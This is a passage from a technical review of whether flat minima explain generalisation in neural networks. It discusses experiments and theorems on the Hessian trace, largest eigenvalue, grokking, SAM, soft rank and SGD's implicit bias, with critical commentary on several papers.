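|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 100 | 4 |
| Hessian trace | 22.3 | 22.3 |
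| Largest eigenvalue | 0.22 | about 3 |
| Squared length of the weight vector | 485,000 | 68 |

The memorising network is about 14 times flatter as measured by the largest eigenvalue. But under the quadratic approximation, a PAC-Bayes measure with the origin as its reference point would strongly favour the generalising network, because the traces are equal and the squared distances from the origin differ by a factor of about 7,000.

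### Grokking: testing whether flatness is necessary

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, stays close to chance on new data for a long time, and then quite suddenly generalises, which gives researchers another way to separate memorising from generalising. Han, Adilova and colleagues used it in *Flatness is necessary, neural collapse is not* (NeurIPS 2025). According to Harwani, they added a penalty that pushed networks towards sharper solutions, found that it delayed generalisation, and concluded that flatness is necessary. They measured relative flatness, which they computed in practice using the last-layer upper bound discussed earlier.

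Preventing flatness is a reasonable way to test whether generalisation needs it if the penalty does no other harm, but Opazo shows that this one does. Pushing the bound upwards also enlarges the shift shared by all the logits, which raises the bound without affecting predictions but changes how strongly the penalty affects everything else.

In Opazo's own CIFAR-10 runs, networks with the penalty were on average 10.6 percentage points less accurate than networks without it. After Opazo removed the penalty and made planned changes to the optimiser, accuracy rose by 11.9 points. So the penalty suppresses generalisation. A run could isolate a delay after memorisation only if it fitted its training data and also showed a gap of at least ten points on test data. None of the five runs did both, as three only fitted the training data and two only showed the gap. When the shared shift was removed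 from the penalty, only one or two of five runs met both conditions, depending on the version. These results leave open whether relative flatness is necessary.

Harwani tested the opposite claim, that flatness is sufficient for generalisation. Harwani trained small transformers on addition modulo 97 or 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, although their solutions were by far the flattest as measured by the largest eigenvalue. With weight decay, alone or combined with SAM, 99% of 200 runs generalised, even though their solutions were sharper.

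Because the SAM networks were trained without weight decay, some of their flatness may come from growing logits. Harwani also reports the largest eigenvalue divided by the squared length of the weights, but this makes networks with long weight vectors look even flatter. The experiment is still good evidence that a low largest eigenvalue is neither sufficient nor necessary for generalisation on this task. It does not establish whether the same is true of relative flatness, and Harwani accepts that the results need not contradict those of Han and colleagues.

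SAM did help when combined with weight decay. Together they generalised in as little as a quarter of the epochs that weight decay took alone, or about half the computation, since each SAM update takes roughly twice as much. Harwani explains this by arguing that SAM makes some memorising solutions unstable. In a quadratic approximation, gradient descent with learning rate η can settle only where the largest eigenvalue λ is below 2/η. SAM replaces λ in this condition with λ(1 + γλ), where γ is positive and grows with SAM's radius. If η and γ are both 1, gradient descent is stable for eigenvalues up to 2 but SAM only up to 1, so SAM leaves minima whose largest eigenvalue is between 1 and 2, while gradient descent can stay there. Weight decay must first shrink the weights until the memorising solution falls in this range.

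### Stable minima and the number of inputs

Several researchers have tried to prove that every minimum at which gradient descent is stable must generalise. Such a result would be useful because it would cover any solution that training reaches, and the learning rate alone would set the limit on sharpness.

The memorising network above has a largest eigenvalue of 0.22, so gradient descent is stable there at any learning rate below about 9, yet the network fails on nearly every new input. Any generalisation guarantee that covers all stable minima of such networks must therefore be too weak to be useful on this problem. The generalising network is stable only at learning rates below about 0.6.

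Whether the construction that makes memorisation flat works depends on the number of inputs. It needs a hidden unit that responds to one training example and no others, which is possible only if that example is a corner of the region that contains the data. With 30 inputs, each either 1 or −1, every training example is a corner and the construction always works, but with a single input it fails for most examples because only the smallest and largest training values are corners.

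### A positive result for Gaussian inputs

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, prove a more favourable result. They judge that earlier bounds based on flatness either do not apply to their problem or are too loose. Their inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, and there are as many inputs as training examples. The labels follow a multi-index model, in which they depend on only a few directions in the input space. The network has two layers, no bias and at least as many hidden units as training examples. The hidden units can use ReLUs or other homogeneous functions, for which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by a power of that number.

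They prove two results about networks that fit the training data exactly. The first is about a class of bad networks whose hidden units point away from the directions that determine the labels. With ReLUs, the trace of such a network is at least about √n times the lowest possible, even after the rescaling that lowers it most. With 10,000 examples, this is a factor of about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling can make a bad network flatter, but in this setting it cannot make a network of this class one of the flattest.

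The second result is that every network whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum has a small error on new data. This requires that the true function is a sum of functions that each depend on one direction of the input, that the labels have very little noise, and that the network can approximate the true function closely. The error then shrinks at best in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. The theorem does not cover deep networks, realistic images and text, or solutions that are merely flatter than average.

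Vardhan and colleagues attribute the difference between their positive result and Wen and colleagues' negative one to the type of input, and say that their result also holds for networks with a bias. This looks doubtful, because a thousand Gaussian points in a thousand dimensions are all corners of the smallest convex region that contains them, so Wen and colleagues' theorem applies to them too. Each point lies about 32 units from the origin, while the others rarely extend beyond 4 in its direction. A hidden unit with a suitable bias can therefore respond to one training point and almost never to a new one. Leaving out the bias probably matters more for the positive result than using Gaussian inputs.

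### Counting the steep directions

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, argue that flatness does predict generalisation if one measures it by the soft rank of the Hessian,

soft rank = Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + λ),

where the hᵢ are the eigenvalues and λ is the weight decay coefficient. An eigenvalue much larger than λ adds about 1 to the sum, however large it is, and one much smaller than λ adds almost nothing. The soft rank is therefore roughly the number of directions in which the data constrain the weights more strongly than weight decay does.

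With λ = 0.1, the soft rank is about 100 for the earlier minimum A and 9,091 for B. The single eigenvalue of 100 that dominates A's epsilon-sharpness adds only 1. At the same λ, the soft rank also ranks the memorising and generalising networks correctly, giving 69 for the memorising network and at most about 52 for the generalising one. Their traces are equal, but the memorising network's curvature is spread evenly over 100 directions, which makes its soft rank as high as possible.

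Shoham and colleagues prove that as the number of training examples n grows and the network stays the same, n times the expected gap between test and training loss approaches a limit no greater than the soft rank, and close to it when λ is small. With 50,000 examples, a soft rank of 100 would mean a gap of about 0.002, and one of 9,091 a gap of about 0.18. The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and that its errors and confidence are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs. It also relies on having many examples for a fixed network, which is not the usual situation for networks with more weights than examples.

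If the model is not calibrated, the gap also depends on the ratio of its errors to its uncertainty. For an overfitted network, this ratio cannot be estimated from the training data, because the network makes almost no errors on them. The soft rank is then only part of the estimate, and the missing part is largest when the network is confidently wrong on new data.

Shoham and colleagues tested the measure on three small networks, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They varied the number of training examples, weight decay, batch size and learning rate, and approximated the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix.

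| Measure on the training data | Kendall's tau with the generalisation gap |
|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 |
| Log determinant, including λ | 0.82 |
| Soft rank, block approximation | 0.78 |
| Soft rank, diagonal only | 0.68 |
| Trace | 0.28 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 |

A tau of 0.84 is very high, but two features of the test make a high score easier to reach. The soft rank and log determinant include the weight decay coefficient, which varied between networks, while the trace and largest eigenvalue do not. Some of their advantage may therefore come from information about how each network was regularised. The collection also mixes datasets and architectures, so a measure can score well by reflecting which dataset a network was trained on. A per-hyperparameter average like that of Jiang and colleagues would show how much of the correlation remains. The block approximation makes the soft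 rank practical for somewhat larger networks, but these experiments do not test it on transformers.

### Whether ordinary training seeks flatness at all

Explanations that attribute generalisation to flatness often assume that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) prefers flat minima. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) solve a model in which SGD does not necessarily prefer them. The model is a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn. The labels are a linear function of the input plus noise that the network cannot fit.

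Earlier theory suggests that, in the limit of a small learning rate, SGD converges to the minimum at which the gradient varies least from batch to batch. Xu and colleagues prove that this criterion determines the sharpness of the solution, whatever the initial weights. SGD reaches the flattest minimum if the label noise is equal and uncorrelated across the outputs, but a sharper one if some outputs are noisier than others.

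Consider two layers, two independent inputs with variance 1, and two outputs that each copy one input. The lowest possible Hessian trace is 8. The formula gives the following values for the solution that SGD chooses:

| Standard deviation of the noise on the two outputs | Hessian trace |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 8.0 |
| 1 and 0.1 | 18.7 |
| 1 and 0.01 | 145.7 |

The trace rises because the last-layer weights for the quiet output add little to the variation in the gradient. SGD can increase these weights while shrinking the first-layer weights, which reduces the variation caused by the noisy output. The curvature of squared loss does not depend on the noise, so the larger last-layer weights make the minimum sharper.

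Xu and colleagues also trained fully connected, recurrent and transformer networks, and found that solutions were sharper when the noise was more uneven across outputs. Full-batch gradient descent does not have this bias, because its gradient does not vary between batches. In one experiment, switching to it stopped sharpness from rising.

The model helps explain which minima SGD reaches, but not why some minima generalise better. If the training inputs vary in every direction, all the global minima of the model compute the same function. The solutions with traces of 8.0 and 145.7 therefore make identical predictions on new data.
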